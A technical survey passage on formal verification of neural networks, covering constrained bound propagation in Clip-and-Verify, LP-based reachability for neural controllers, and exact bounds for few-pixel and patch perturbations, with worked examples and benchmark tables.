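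Branch and bound on hidden neurons also gives linear constraints on the input x. It creates two subproblems for a ReLU with input y, one with y ≤ 0 and the other with y ≥ 0. Beyond the first layer, y is not linear in x, but the verifier already has lower and upper bounds on y that are linear in x. If y ≤ 0, the linear lower bound must also be at most zero, and if y ≥ 0, the linear upper bound must be at least zero.

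Hidden intervals computed under such constraints can be wrong for some inputs in the box. They still satisfy the rule that an interval must never be too narrow, because they only have to hold for inputs that could still be counterexamples in the current subproblem. The verifier has already handled the other inputs or will handle them in another subproblem.

Constraints from several output conditions can soundly be applied together when the property is "f1 ≥ 0 or f2 ≥ 0", since a counterexample must violate both conditions. When the property is "f1 ≥ 0 and f2 ≥ 0", each condition needs its own run. Zhou and colleagues describe applying the constraints together in the "and" case, which is unsound if taken literally. For example, take f1 = x and f2 = −x on the interval [−1, 1]. The first condition remains unverified where x ≤ 0, and the second where x ≥ 0. Applying both constraints leaves only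 x = 0, where both conditions hold, so the verifier would "prove" a false property.

### One constraint, one multiplier

Take any number β ≥ 0. Every allowed x satisfies g·x + h ≤ 0, so adding β(g·x + h) to the linear bound can only lower its value there. Dropping the constraint afterwards can only lower the minimum further. For a box with centre c and half-widths r, the box formula then gives a valid lower bound:

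D(β) = (a + βg)·c − Σ |a_i + βg_i|·r_i + b + βh.

Theorem 3.1 of Clip-and-Verify states that the best β gives the exact constrained minimum if some point of the box satisfies the constraint. This is the intersection formula from the first section, with a half-space as one of the two sets. A linear function has a finite maximum over a half-space only if its coefficients are a non-negative multiple of g, so the search over vectors w reduces to a search over one number, β.

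D is concave and piecewise linear, and each absolute value contributes one kink, at β = −a_i/g_i. For a given β, some corner of the box minimizes (a + βg)·x, and the slope of D is g·x + h at that corner, which is the amount by which the corner violates the constraint. As β passes each kink, one coordinate of the corner jumps to the other end of its interval. The best β is the kink where the violation changes sign, or zero if the original worst corner already satisfies the constraint.

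In the running example, take the box of ±0.3 around x0, without the valid pixel range, where the lower number was 0.05. Now suppose that pixels 1 and 3 must have a total brightness of at least 0.5. In the standard form this is −x1 − x3 + 0.5 ≤ 0, and

D(β) = 2 − 0.2β − 0.3(|2 − β| + |1 − β| + 3.5).

| Range of β | x1 and x3 at the worst corner | Slope of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.2 and −0.1 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
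| 1 to 2 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 |
| above 2 | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.5 − 1.3 = −0.8 |

The slope changes sign at β = 1, where D = 0.45. The constraint therefore raises the bound from 0.05 to 0.45.

The algorithm sorts the kinks and adds up the changes in slope until the slope changes sign, which takes on the order of n log n steps for n inputs. Zhou and colleagues show that this is the greedy algorithm for the continuous knapsack problem, which fills a knapsack with divisible goods in order of value per unit of weight. In the example, the worst corner misses the constraint by 0.4. Repairing the violation by raising pixel 3 adds 1 to the bound per unit, while raising pixel 1 adds 2 per unit. The attacker therefore raises pixel 3 by 0.4, from −0.1 to 0.3, and the bound goes up by 0.4. A greedy algorithm of the same kind also handles the ℓ1 ball with a valid pixel range.

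The verifier can also detect an empty subproblem before it searches for β. If g·x + h is positive at the corner of the box where it is smallest, no point in the box satisfies the constraint, and the subproblem needs no further work.

The same derivation works for other sets, with the set's own formula in place of the box formula. For the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.3, the sum in D becomes 0.3‖a + βg‖2. D then has no kinks to sort, but it is still concave, so a one-dimensional search finds the best multiplier, β = 0.32. The bound rises only from 0.867 to 0.874, because the ball's worst input has x1 + x3 = 0.46, which already nearly satisfies the constraint.

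### Several constraints

With m constraints, each gets its own multiplier, and D becomes a concave function of m variables. Clip-and-Verify increases D by coordinate ascent, using the sorting procedure to optimize one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed. Every set of non-negative multipliers gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any step. In practice it makes a single pass over the constraints.

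Coordinate ascent can stop short of the optimum because D has kinks. If the constraint x3 ≤ 0.2 is added to the running example, the attacker can no longer raise pixel 3 to 0.3 and has to raise pixel 1 to 0.3 instead, so the true minimum is 0.55. Coordinate ascent sets the multiplier of the brightness constraint to 1, after which changing either multiplier alone lowers D. It therefore stays at 0.45, however many passes it makes and whichever constraint it starts with. Raising both multipliers together by 1 would give 0.55.

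Zhou and colleagues measured the typical loss on a hard ACAS Xu instance, over 30 million of these problems:

| Method | Time | Average error of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate ascent | 0.0028 s | 0.00085 |
| Gurobi, at most 1 iteration | 2.08 s | 0.401 |
| Gurobi, at most 10 iterations | 2.47 s | 0.0007 |
| Gurobi, full solve | 2.50 s | 0 |

Limiting the LP solver's iterations saves almost no time, because most of the time goes into preparing each problem. Coordinate ascent is about 880 times as fast as the LP solver limited to ten iterations, with a similar error.

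The times must be for whole batches of problems, although the appendix gives them per call. At 0.0028 seconds each, 30 million calls would take 23 hours, but Clip-and-Verify solved this instance in 6.9 seconds. If all 30 million problems fit into 6.9 seconds, each batch holds at least 12,000, and Gurobi takes at most about 0.2 milliseconds per problem. So Gurobi solves a single small LP quickly, and much of the advantage over Gurobi comes from solving thousands of problems in parallel.

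Existing LP solvers for GPUs suit one huge problem better than millions of tiny ones. Google's PDLP also cannot be stopped early safely. With a limit of 20 iterations, it returned no valid bound in 38% of cases.

### Shrinking the box

Sorting once per neuron and constraint still takes significant time in total, so Clip-and-Verify also has a faster method called relaxed clipping. It replaces the cut box with the smallest box that contains it, then uses the ordinary box formula for every neuron. The method that optimizes β separately for each neuron is called complete clipping.

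For one constraint, the smallest box has a closed form. The new limit for x_i is found by setting every other coordinate to the end of its interval that makes g·x smallest, then solving g·x + h = 0 for x_i. This is an upper limit if g_i is positive and a lower limit if g_i is negative. A limit outside the old interval changes nothing. Updating all the coordinates takes time proportional to n.

In the running example, relaxed clipping has no effect. Pixel 3 can be as bright as 0.5, so the constraint x1 + x3 ≥ 0.5 only requires x1 ≥ 0. Pixel 1 can be as bright as 0.8, so the constraint only requires x3 ≥ −0.3. Both limits lie outside the box, so the bound stays at 0.05.

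Relaxed clipping works much better on constraints left over from a failed proof. If the box is ±0.4 around x0, the same linear bound has a minimum of 2 − 0.4 × 6.5 = −0.6. A counterexample can only lie where the bound is at most zero, so x1 must be within 0.6/2 = 0.3 of its worst value, x2 within 0.6/3 = 0.2, and x3 within 0.6. These three intervals shrink from a width of 0.8 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, while x4 keeps its full range. The new box has only 7% of the old volume, and the next round of bound propagation has to cover only that box.

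With several constraints, Clip-and-Verify clips the original box with each one in parallel and keeps the tightest limits. Applying the constraints one after another can give tighter limits, but the result then depends on the order. If x3 ≤ 0.2 comes first, x1 + x3 ≥ 0.5 raises the lower limit of x1 to 0.3. In the other order, that limit stays at 0.2. Theorem B.2 of the appendix attributes this dependence to the intersection of the constraints, which cannot be right, because the intersection is the same in any order and only the intermediate boxes differ.

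#### Reusing stored bounds

Linear bounds computed over a box remain valid on any smaller box inside it, so the verifier can keep their coefficients and concretize them again over the smaller box, without a new backward pass for every hidden neuron. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that reconcretizing the bounds can take 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating them all again.

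The stored coefficients do not benefit from the tighter relaxations that the new box would allow, but the final margin does, because the verifier computes it with a fresh backward pass that uses the new hidden intervals. In the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2, splitting the interval [−1, 1] in half and reusing the old bound on f did not improve the bound. If the verifier instead reuses only the stored bound on the ReLU's input, which is x itself, it finds that the ReLU is stable on each half, and a fresh final pass gives the exact minimum of 0.

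### Using a constraint only in the last step

Before Clip-and-Verify, β-CROWN used multipliers for ReLU splits. In theory it can also use them when bounding hidden neurons, but Zhou and colleagues note that implementations usually kept the hidden neurons' intervals from the start of the run and optimized only the final bound. *PREMAP* (2024) uses the same kind of multiplier to approximate the set of inputs that lead to a given output.

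A small network from the Clip-and-Verify appendix shows what this leaves out. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x1 − 7x2 + 6) − ReLU(5x1 − x2 − 7),

with x1 in [−1, 2] and x2 in [−2, 1], and consider the subproblem in which the input of the first ReLU is at most zero. That ReLU returns 0, so f is minus the other ReLU, whose input ranges over [−13, 5] on the whole box.

| Use of the constraint x1 − 7x2 + 6 ≤ 0 | Lower bound on f |
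|---|---|
| Only to set the first ReLU to 0 | −5 |
| Also when concretizing the final bound | −2.78 |
| Also when computing the other ReLU's interval | 0 |

Under the constraint, the other ReLU's input is at most −3, so it also returns 0 and f is 0. Concretizing the final bound over the exact region does not prove that f is 0, because that ReLU's upper line is still computed from the interval [−13, 5].

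Zhou and colleagues use this example to show that complete clipping gives a tighter bound than relaxed clipping, which gives −2 in their calculation. However, they do not set the first ReLU to 0, which a verifier would do after splitting on it. If they did, relaxed clipping would also give 0, because it shrinks the box enough to push the other ReLU's input below −2.7. The property f ≥ 0 is false on the full box, since f(2, 1) = −1 on the other side of the split.

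### What clipping gains

The table shows how clipping affects branch and bound on the input for three VNN-COMP benchmarks: the control benchmark LSNC, ACAS Xu, and nn4sys, whose networks replace parts of computer systems. It gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the verified instances. In the relaxed version, the verifier clips the box after splitting it.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
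|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removes 96% of the subproblems on LSNC and 79% on ACAS Xu, but it reduces the total time by much less. On LSNC each remaining subproblem takes about 20 times as long as before, so the total time falls by only 27%. On nn4sys complete clipping halves the number of subproblems but takes 80% longer overall. Relaxed clipping is the safer default because it saved time on all three benchmarks, and it is also the fastest choice on ACAS Xu and nn4sys.

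The gains on a few hard instances were much larger than these averages. On the ACAS Xu instance from the LP comparison, α,β-CROWN without clipping timed out at two minutes, while every version of clipping finished in under ten seconds. This was the only additional instance that clipping verified across the table's three benchmarks, raising the ACAS Xu total from 138 to 139.

Larger control problems show the benefit of complete clipping most clearly. To show that a controller stabilizes a flying quadrotor, the verifier has to prove that a Lyapunov function V satisfies the required condition inside a thin shell, such as 0.2 ≤ V(x) ≤ 0.20001, within a large box of states. A counterexample must lie in the shell and violate the condition, so all the constraints apply together. On the two-dimensional quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours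 and 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

For image classifiers, where verifiers split on hidden neurons, the gains are moderate. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where at most 168 instances could be verified, clipping raised the number verified from 119 to 126 with β-CROWN, and from 121 to 131 with BICCOS, a version that adds cutting planes. It also reduced the average number of subproblems with β-CROWN from 1,536 to 153.

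Applying complete clipping to every neuron is not worthwhile on these networks. Zhou and colleagues rank the unstable neurons in each layer by how much their relaxation is likely to loosen the final bound, and clip only the top few. On one CIFAR-10 network, clipping the top 20 per layer verified 86 images at 4.2 seconds per image. Clipping all the neurons further reduced the number of subproblems by more than half, but took 8.2 seconds per image and verified one fewer image because of a timeout. On LSNC, whose networks are small, clipping every neuron was fastest.

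### Polytopes in control problems

Control researchers used linear programs (LPs) for concretization before Clip-and-Verify, because the state sets they study are often low-dimensional polytopes. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi et al., 2021) bounds the states that a system controlled by a neural network can reach. It encloses the next states in a polytope whose facet directions are chosen in advance. For each direction, CROWN bounds the next state by a linear function of the current one, and an LP over the current polytope finds how far the next state can extend in that direction. If the current set is an ℓp ball, the dual-norm formula replaces the LP and gives the same bounds about ten times as fast. If the facet directions are the coordinate axes, as in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), the enclosing polytope is a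 box.

Backward reachability analysis finds the states that lead into an obstacle. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) bounds these states with a box by solving two LPs for each coordinate of the state. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) keeps the polytope instead. If CROWN proves that Mx + n is a lower bound on the quantities that define the obstacle, then only states where Mx + n is below the obstacle's limits can reach it. DRIP adds these inequalities to the current set, runs CROWN again on the smaller set, and repeats. Clip-and-Verify used failed bounds in the same way three years later.

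DRIP also uses the polytope to bound the hidden neurons, whereas earlier methods enlarged it to a box before running CROWN. It puts the matrix of the polytope's vertices in front of the network as a linear layer, as the simplex method does for ℓ1 balls, and concretizes by taking the smallest value at any vertex. In the running example, the constraint x1 + x3 ≥ 0.5 cuts the square of allowed values for pixels 1 and 3 into a pentagon. The term 2x1 + x3 is smallest at the vertex (0.2, 0.3), which again gives a bound of 0.45.

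DRIP's bounds were up to 371 times as tight as those of earlier methods, and each run took about 0.3 seconds. But the vertex method only suits systems with few dimensions, since even a box in n dimensions has 2^n vertices. For larger systems, DRIP has a variant that uses boxes for the relaxation instead.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) uses neither vertices nor LP solvers. To bound c·x over all inputs with f(x) ≤ 0, it minimizes c·x + γf(x) for a multiplier γ ≥ 0. The argument is the same as for β, but applied to the network itself instead of a linear bound on it. CROWN can handle the sum by treating c·x as a skip connection from the input to the output. Each new γ requires a new backward pass, whereas Clip-and-Verify searches for β with stored coefficients. The advantage is that the verifier can tune the slopes of the relaxations together with γ.

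An output constraint makes the interval of a hidden neuron depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so Kotha and colleagues go through the layers repeatedly. The amount of computation grows with the square of the network's depth. On a simple system with two state variables, the set they computed for ten steps back had 1.46 times the volume of the true one. The previous method, ReBreach-LP, gave a set with about 4,000 times the true volume and took more than twice as long. Kotha and colleagues did not compare with DRIP on this task because its code was numerically unstable over ten steps.

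The same method helps verify robustness, where the output constraint is that the attack succeeds. On an object detector with 167,000 neurons, Kotha and colleagues tested the 116 instances that α,β-CROWN could not prove immediately. α,β-CROWN verified 48 of them within five minutes each, and adding the output constraint verified 6 more. To limit computation, they applied the constraint only to the last two hidden layers.

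Yarbrough and colleagues return to LPs in November 2026, but only for the final bound. Their method, Fit-LRP, accepts a union of polytopes. Following the rule for unions, it solves one small LP per polytope and takes the worst result, which is exact for the given linear bound. In the spacecraft problem, the state has four dimensions and the verifier must prove that a function is negative. For one of the velocity limits, concretizing the linear upper bound over the bounding box gives +23.1. The maximum of the same linear function over the true region is −0.82, which completes the proof without splitting.

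The region in this problem has a hole in the middle, where the dock is excluded, and Yarbrough and colleagues divide the rest into four polytopes. The hole doesn't change the bound for the unsplit problem, because the convex hull fills it, and a single LP over the octagons would also return −0.82. The four pieces matter once the verifier has split the box, because the hole can then cover much or all of a smaller box.

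Across their spacecraft and Lyapunov benchmarks, Fit-LRP needed 47 times fewer subproblems on the hardest region and reduced the worst-case time by a factor of 15. With each region verified separately, it was 6.1 times as fast on one CPU as α,β-CROWN on a GPU. Yarbrough and colleagues justify focusing on the last step by citing Salman and colleagues, who found that better hidden intervals bring limited gains. But that finding concerns relaxations over a fixed input set. Constraints shrink the set, and in the two-ReLU example above, most of the gain came from tightening the hidden interval. Fit-LRP also works with Clip-and-Verify, which then tightens the bounds on hidden neurons while the LPs compute the final bound.

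## Changes to a few pixels or to one patch

Some attackers change only a few pixels but can change them completely, for example by turning a black pixel white. The ℓ0 ball of radius t around x0 contains every valid image that differs from x0 in at most t pixels. Its name comes from the ℓ0 "norm", which counts the non-zero entries of a vector.

This ball is a union of boxes, one for each choice of t pixels. In each box, those pixels range over [0, 1] and the others stay fixed. The union is not convex, because the average of two images with different pixels changed can differ from x0 in 2t pixels. It also has too many boxes to check one by one, since an MNIST image has about 16 billion choices of four pixels. But concretizing a linear bound over the whole union takes only one pass over the coefficients.

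### Adding the t worst contributions

If the attacker changes a pixel at all, the most harmful choice is to push it to the end of its range. The contribution of pixel i is the resulting drop in the linear bound,

c_i = max{a_i(x0_i − l_i), a_i(x0_i − u_i)},

where [l_i, u_i] is the pixel's range. This is |a_i| times the room m_i from the section on boxes. The pixels contribute independently, so the worst attack uses the t largest contributions:

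minimum of a·x + b = a·x0 + b − (sum of the t largest c_i).

In the running example, with range [0, 1], the contributions are:

| Pixel | Coefficient | Most harmful change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 to 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 to 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0 | 0.25 |

For t = 2, the attacker changes pixels 1 and 2, which lowers the bound from 2.0 to 0.70. In the bounding box, all four pixels can change, so the bound is 2.0 − 1.75 = 0.25.

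Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call this the top-t bound. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) had already used a simpler sum of this kind in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. Their formula, for the first layer of a network, subtracts the t largest |a_i|. It is valid for pixels in [0, 1], but it allows every pixel to move by a full unit, whatever its starting value. In the example it subtracts 3 + 2 and gives −3.0.

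The ranges can be any intervals. If the attacker can change two pixels by at most 0.3 each, the contributions are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15, and the bound is 1.10. Pixels the attacker cannot change have zero contribution. The same formula works for text when the attacker may replace at most t words, with one contribution per word.

In a colour image, an attacker who picks a pixel controls all its channels, so the verifier must sum each pixel's channels before selecting the t largest sums. Suppose that t = 1 and that coordinates 1 and 3 of the example are two channels of one pixel, while coordinates 2 and 4 are two channels of another. The pixel sums are 1.2 and 0.55, so the exact bound is 0.80. Using only the largest single channel would give 1.00, which is invalid. The bound would be valid but loose, at 0.70, if the verifier used the two largest channels regardless of pixel.

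As with the clipped ℓ1 ball, the verifier can select the t largest contributions without a full sort. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's GPU code, each thread keeps the t largest contributions it has seen, and the threads then merge their lists. This takes about as long as computing the box formula. To save memory, the code stores the contributions as 32-bit numbers, so the bound stays valid only if the conversion rounds each drop upward.

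### The convex hull, and a polytope with almost the same volume

A linear function has the same extremes over the ℓ0 ball as over its convex hull, so the top-t bound is also exact for the hull. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen work out what the hull looks like. For each pixel, let d_i be the fraction of the available room that a change uses up. Raising pixel 2 from 0.9 to 0.95 uses half the room above it, and so does lowering it to 0.45, because there is nine times as much room below. The hull is the set of images in the box with

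d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n ≤ t.

Without the box, this inequality describes a polytope that resembles an ℓ1 ball but is stretched by a different amount in each direction. If x0 is at the centre of the box and all the ranges are equally wide, the polytope is an ordinary ℓ1 ball.

The box and the polytope are both convex and both contain the ℓ0 ball, so their intersection contains the hull. For the converse, it is enough to show that every corner of the intersection is in the ℓ0 ball, since a compact convex set is the hull of its corners. Suppose that some d_i at a corner is strictly between 0 and 1. If the d_i sum to less than t, this d_i can move slightly in both directions within the set, so the point is the midpoint of two others and cannot be a corner. If they sum to t, which is a whole number, a second pixel must also have a fractional value. Either value can then increase slightly while the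 other decreases by the same amount, so the point is again a midpoint. Every corner therefore has only zeros and ones, with at most t ones, and so is in the ℓ0 ball.

By volume, the polytope alone looks like a good substitute for the hull. The polytope's volume is t^n/n! times that of the box. The hull's share of the box is the probability that n random numbers drawn uniformly from [0, 1] add up to at most t. For the four pixels in the example and t = 2, the polytope has 67% of the box's volume and the hull has 50%. For t = 2 and 20 pixels, the polytope is only about 0.002% larger than the hull, and the difference shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows.

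The bounds are nevertheless much worse. Over the polytope, the attacker can use the whole budget on a single pixel, so the drop is t times the largest contribution. In the example, the drop is 2 × 1.00, which gives a lower bound of 0.00, compared with 0.70 over the hull and 0.25 over the box. The worst point sets pixel 1 to −0.5, at the end of a long thin spike in the polytope. The spike adds almost nothing to the volume, but the support function depends only on how far the set extends in one direction.

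A multiplier connects the three numbers. For any λ ≥ 0, the drop over the hull is at most

tλ + Σ max(c_i − λ, 0),

because adding λ(t − Σ d_i) to the drop cannot lower it, and the best d_i is then 1 where c_i exceeds λ and 0 elsewhere. Setting λ = 0 gives the box, and setting λ to the largest contribution gives the polytope. Any λ between the t-th and the next largest contribution is exact. In the example, λ = 0.3 gives 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3.

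Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the formulas inside GPUPoly on random subsets of up to 200 pixels, for t from 1 to 6. The exact formula always succeeded at least as often as the box formula. For t above 4, even the box formula did better than the polytope formula, although the box has an enormous volume. At t = 1 the polytope is the hull, because a sum of at most 1 keeps every d_i at or below 1.

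### Why the exact step often fails over all pixels

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran GPUPoly with the exact formula on the smallest ℓ0 ball, where the attacker can change any one pixel. They used the first 100 test images for each network. Calzone, an earlier exact verifier, had already determined which of the correctly classified images are robust.

| Network | Robust images | Verified with the top-t bound |
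|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×200, PGD-trained | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, PGD-trained | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST ConvMed, PGD-trained | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST ConvSmall, PGD-trained | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST ConvMed, PGD-trained | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, PGD-trained | 61 | 0 |

Almost all of these images are robust and the last step is exact, so the losses must come from earlier in the calculation, where there are two possible sources.

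A positive bound also proves the label for the whole hull. At t = 1, the hull contains images in which ten pixels each move a tenth of the way to black or white, or in which all 784 pixels each move 1/784 of the way. If the network misclassified any of these images, verification would fail. But networks usually classify images correctly after such faint changes, so misclassifications are unlikely to explain a result of 0 out of 94.

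The relaxation of the hidden neurons is the more likely cause, as it was for ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls. Each neuron's interval comes from the pixel that is worst for that neuron, but the attacker can change only one pixel, which cannot be the worst for every neuron at once. The resulting bound can be very loose. At t = 1, with x0 = 0 and every coordinate in [−1, 1], the hull of the ℓ0 ball is the unit ℓ1 ball. Over that ball, the earlier example with 784 negated ReLUs has a true minimum of −1, and CROWN returns −392.5.

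The simplex relaxation from *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* would also apply at t = 1, and it gives the exact −1 in this example. For larger t, it can represent the polytope, but its current form cannot represent the polytope's intersection with the box. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen did not test this relaxation.

Splitting the set into one case per coordinate also solves the example. If only one coordinate can vary, the other ReLUs have fixed inputs and need no relaxation, and CROWN returns −1. This takes 784 runs, one per pixel, which is feasible. But at t = 2 there are already 306,936 pairs, and for larger t the verifier must handle many choices of pixels in each run.

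### CoVerD: covering the pixels with blocks

CoVerD, which Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, introduced, does this with blocks of pixels. If a network keeps its label when all the pixels in a block change freely, it also keeps its label when any t of them change. CoVerD therefore needs a list of blocks such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a list a covering design. For example, seven blocks of three cover all 21 pairs of seven points:

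{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

Calzone, CoVerD's predecessor, worked this way. It runs GPUPoly on every block, with the block's pixels ranging over [0, 1] and the other pixels fixed. If GPUPoly fails on a block, Calzone covers that block with smaller blocks and tries again. If it fails on a block of only t pixels, an exact solver based on mixed-integer linear programming decides the case. The procedure is complete, so with enough time it either proves robustness or finds an attack.

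Larger blocks cover more sets of pixels, but GPUPoly fails on them more often. Calzone estimates the success rate and running time for each block size from 400 random blocks, and uses dynamic programming to choose the sequence of sizes that should take the least time.

CoVerD improves the first covering. The best constructions come from finite geometry and exist only for particular numbers of points, which do not include 784 or 1,024. CoVerD therefore starts from a construction for more points and deletes the surplus points from every block. Deleting points 5, 6 and 7 from the list above leaves {1,2,3}, {1,4}, {2,4} and {3,4}, plus single points that these blocks already contain. The four blocks cover all six pairs of the remaining points.

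The resulting blocks have different sizes, which allows coverings with fewer blocks. For t = 5, CoVerD's coverings have 15% fewer blocks than the best general lower bound for coverings with blocks of equal size, while Calzone's have 8.4 times as many as that bound. Shapira and colleagues report that CoVerD verified robust images 2.8 times as fast as Calzone on average for t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast for t = 5. It also verified some images for t = 6, within 42 minutes.

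#### What the exact bound adds

CoVerD originally let every pixel in a block change, although the attacker can change only t of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box formula in GPUPoly with the top-t bound. The four blocks above show the effect on the running example with t = 2:

| Block | Box formula | Top-2 bound |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| {1,4} | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| {2,4} | 1.45 | 1.45 |
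| {3,4} | 1.55 | 1.55 |

Covering the pixels raises the box formula's result from 0.25 to 0.50, and the top-2 bound gives the exact value, 0.70. If the constant b were 0.6 lower, the box formula would fail on {1,2,3} and CoVerD would have to split that block into three pairs. The top-2 bound would still succeed in one run.

The top-t bound also succeeds on larger blocks than the box formula does, so Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen could use blocks of up to 200 pixels, compared with at most 99 in Calzone. Larger blocks reduce the minimum number needed to cover all 16 billion sets of four pixels. A block of 99 pixels contains about 3.8 million of these sets, so covering them all takes at least about 4,150 blocks. With blocks of 200 pixels, the minimum is about 242.

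On the hardest benchmark for each network, the new bound made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These ratios understate the gain because they leave out the images on which the original CoVerD reached the five-hour limit every time. On ConvSmall with t = 5, the new version verified all three such images in about one to two and a half hours. Some improvements were small, such as on one ConvBig image with t = 3, where the time fell from 252 minutes to 216.

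When an attack exists, the top-t bound does not help much, because no bound can prove a false property. The verifier has to search until the exact solver finds the attack. On one such image, CoVerD took 2 to 3 minutes, and the new version took between 2 and 21 minutes, depending on the random seed.

The top-t bound is much more useful inside CoVerD than on its own. Most of the image is fixed within a block, so the intervals for hidden neurons are narrower and the relaxations lose less precision. A larger share of the remaining slack then comes from counting too many changed pixels, which the exact top-t formula prevents.

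### A patch at an unknown position

A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but they are all next to each other. In the usual model of a patch attack, the attacker chooses the position of a square of fixed size and gives its pixels any valid values. An n × n patch fits into an m × m image at (m − n + 1)² positions. A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image, and a 32 × 32 patch has 37,249 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image.

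If the patch's position is known, the perturbation set is a box in which the patch pixels range over [0, 1] and all other pixels are fixed. If the position is unknown, the set is the union of these boxes over all possible positions. A verifier can handle the union in one propagation or run a separate propagation for each position.

#### One propagation for all positions

By the rule for unions, the verifier adds up the contributions c_i inside each possible square and subtracts the largest total:

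minimum of a·x + b = a·x0 + b − max over positions L of Σ_{i in L} c_i.

A table of running totals over the image gives the sum for any square patch with three additions or subtractions, whatever the patch's size. The whole step takes time proportional to the number of pixels. The running totals can be much larger than the sum for one patch, so subtracting them can amplify rounding errors, and the safety margin has to cover the rounding in the totals.

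In the running example, suppose the four pixels lie in a row and the patch covers two neighbours. The three possible positions have totals of 1.3, 0.5 and 0.45, so the lower bound is 0.70. This equals the ℓ0 bound only because the two worst pixels are neighbours. If pixels 2 and 3 swapped places, the largest patch total would be 1.2 and the patch bound would rise to 0.80, while the ℓ0 bound would stay at 0.70.

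To compute valid hidden intervals, the verifier must also take the worst patch position for each hidden neuron. One neuron's interval may then reflect a patch in the top left corner and another's a patch in the bottom right, although there is only one patch. The bounds lose precision in the same way for one pixel at an unknown position, which is a 1 × 1 patch.

#### One propagation per position

Propagating bounds separately for each patch position avoids this loss. The verifier computes the hidden intervals and the margin for one box at a time, then returns the smallest margin over all positions. In a convolutional network, first-layer neurons whose filters do not touch the patch have constant values, so they need no relaxation. But the number of runs grows with the area of the image, and 37,249 runs for one photograph would be too many for most purposes.

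As a compromise, a verifier could use windows larger than the patch. Every 5 × 5 patch in a 32 × 32 image fits inside one of 36 windows of 9 × 9 pixels, placed five pixels apart. The verifier could run 36 propagations instead of 784 and use the sliding sum inside each window, much as CoVerD uses the top-t bound inside each block. If verification fails for a window, it can check that window's 25 patch positions separately.

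### The first certified patch defence

Chiang and colleagues published the first certified defence against patches in 2020. They began by breaking two earlier defences that try to find a patch and suppress it. One, Local Gradient Smoothing, appeared to keep 78% accuracy on ImageNet against 42 × 42 patches, but accuracy fell to 14% when the attack took the smoothing step into account.

Their own defence runs IBP once per patch position and takes the worst margin. They train the network to make these bounds positive. Without such training, IBP bounds are usually too loose to prove anything.

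Running every position for every training image takes a long time. On CIFAR-10 with 2 × 2 patches, this took 56 GPU-hours for a small network and certified 39.9% of the test images. Training on ten random positions per image took 0.8 hours and certified 35.6%. A variant in which a second network predicts the most dangerous positions took 3.7 hours and certified 36.0%. Sampling positions during training does not weaken the guarantee, because the final check still covers all of them. It also makes larger networks affordable, and these gained more than sampling had lost:

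| Dataset and patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 2 | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 92.9% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2, large network | 65.8% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5, large network | 47.8% | 30.3% |

Chiang and colleagues also tried to save time by merging the intervals of neighbouring positions after the first layer. Merging groups of 16 positions cut the training time by about a third. For 2 × 2 patches on MNIST, certified accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 89.9%, but for 5 × 5 patches it fell from 59.7% to 38.3%. Merging all the positions would give the same first-layer intervals as a single propagation with a sliding sum, so this result suggests how much that shortcut could reduce accuracy.

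A certificate for a square covers every shape that fits inside it, but not a long thin line with the same number of pixels. When Chiang and colleagues checked lines of 25 pixels on an MNIST network trained for 5 × 5 squares, certified accuracy fell from 59.7% to 32.4%.

For attacks on scattered pixels, the first layer used the formula with the t largest |a_i|, and later layers used ordinary IBP. The comparison method, random ablation, classifies many copies of an image, each with most of its pixels hidden at random.

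| Pixels changed | MNIST: IBP | MNIST: random ablation | CIFAR-10: IBP | CIFAR-10: random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 90.3% | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 79.1% | 31.2% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 86.8% | 29.2% | 25.6% | 45.0% |

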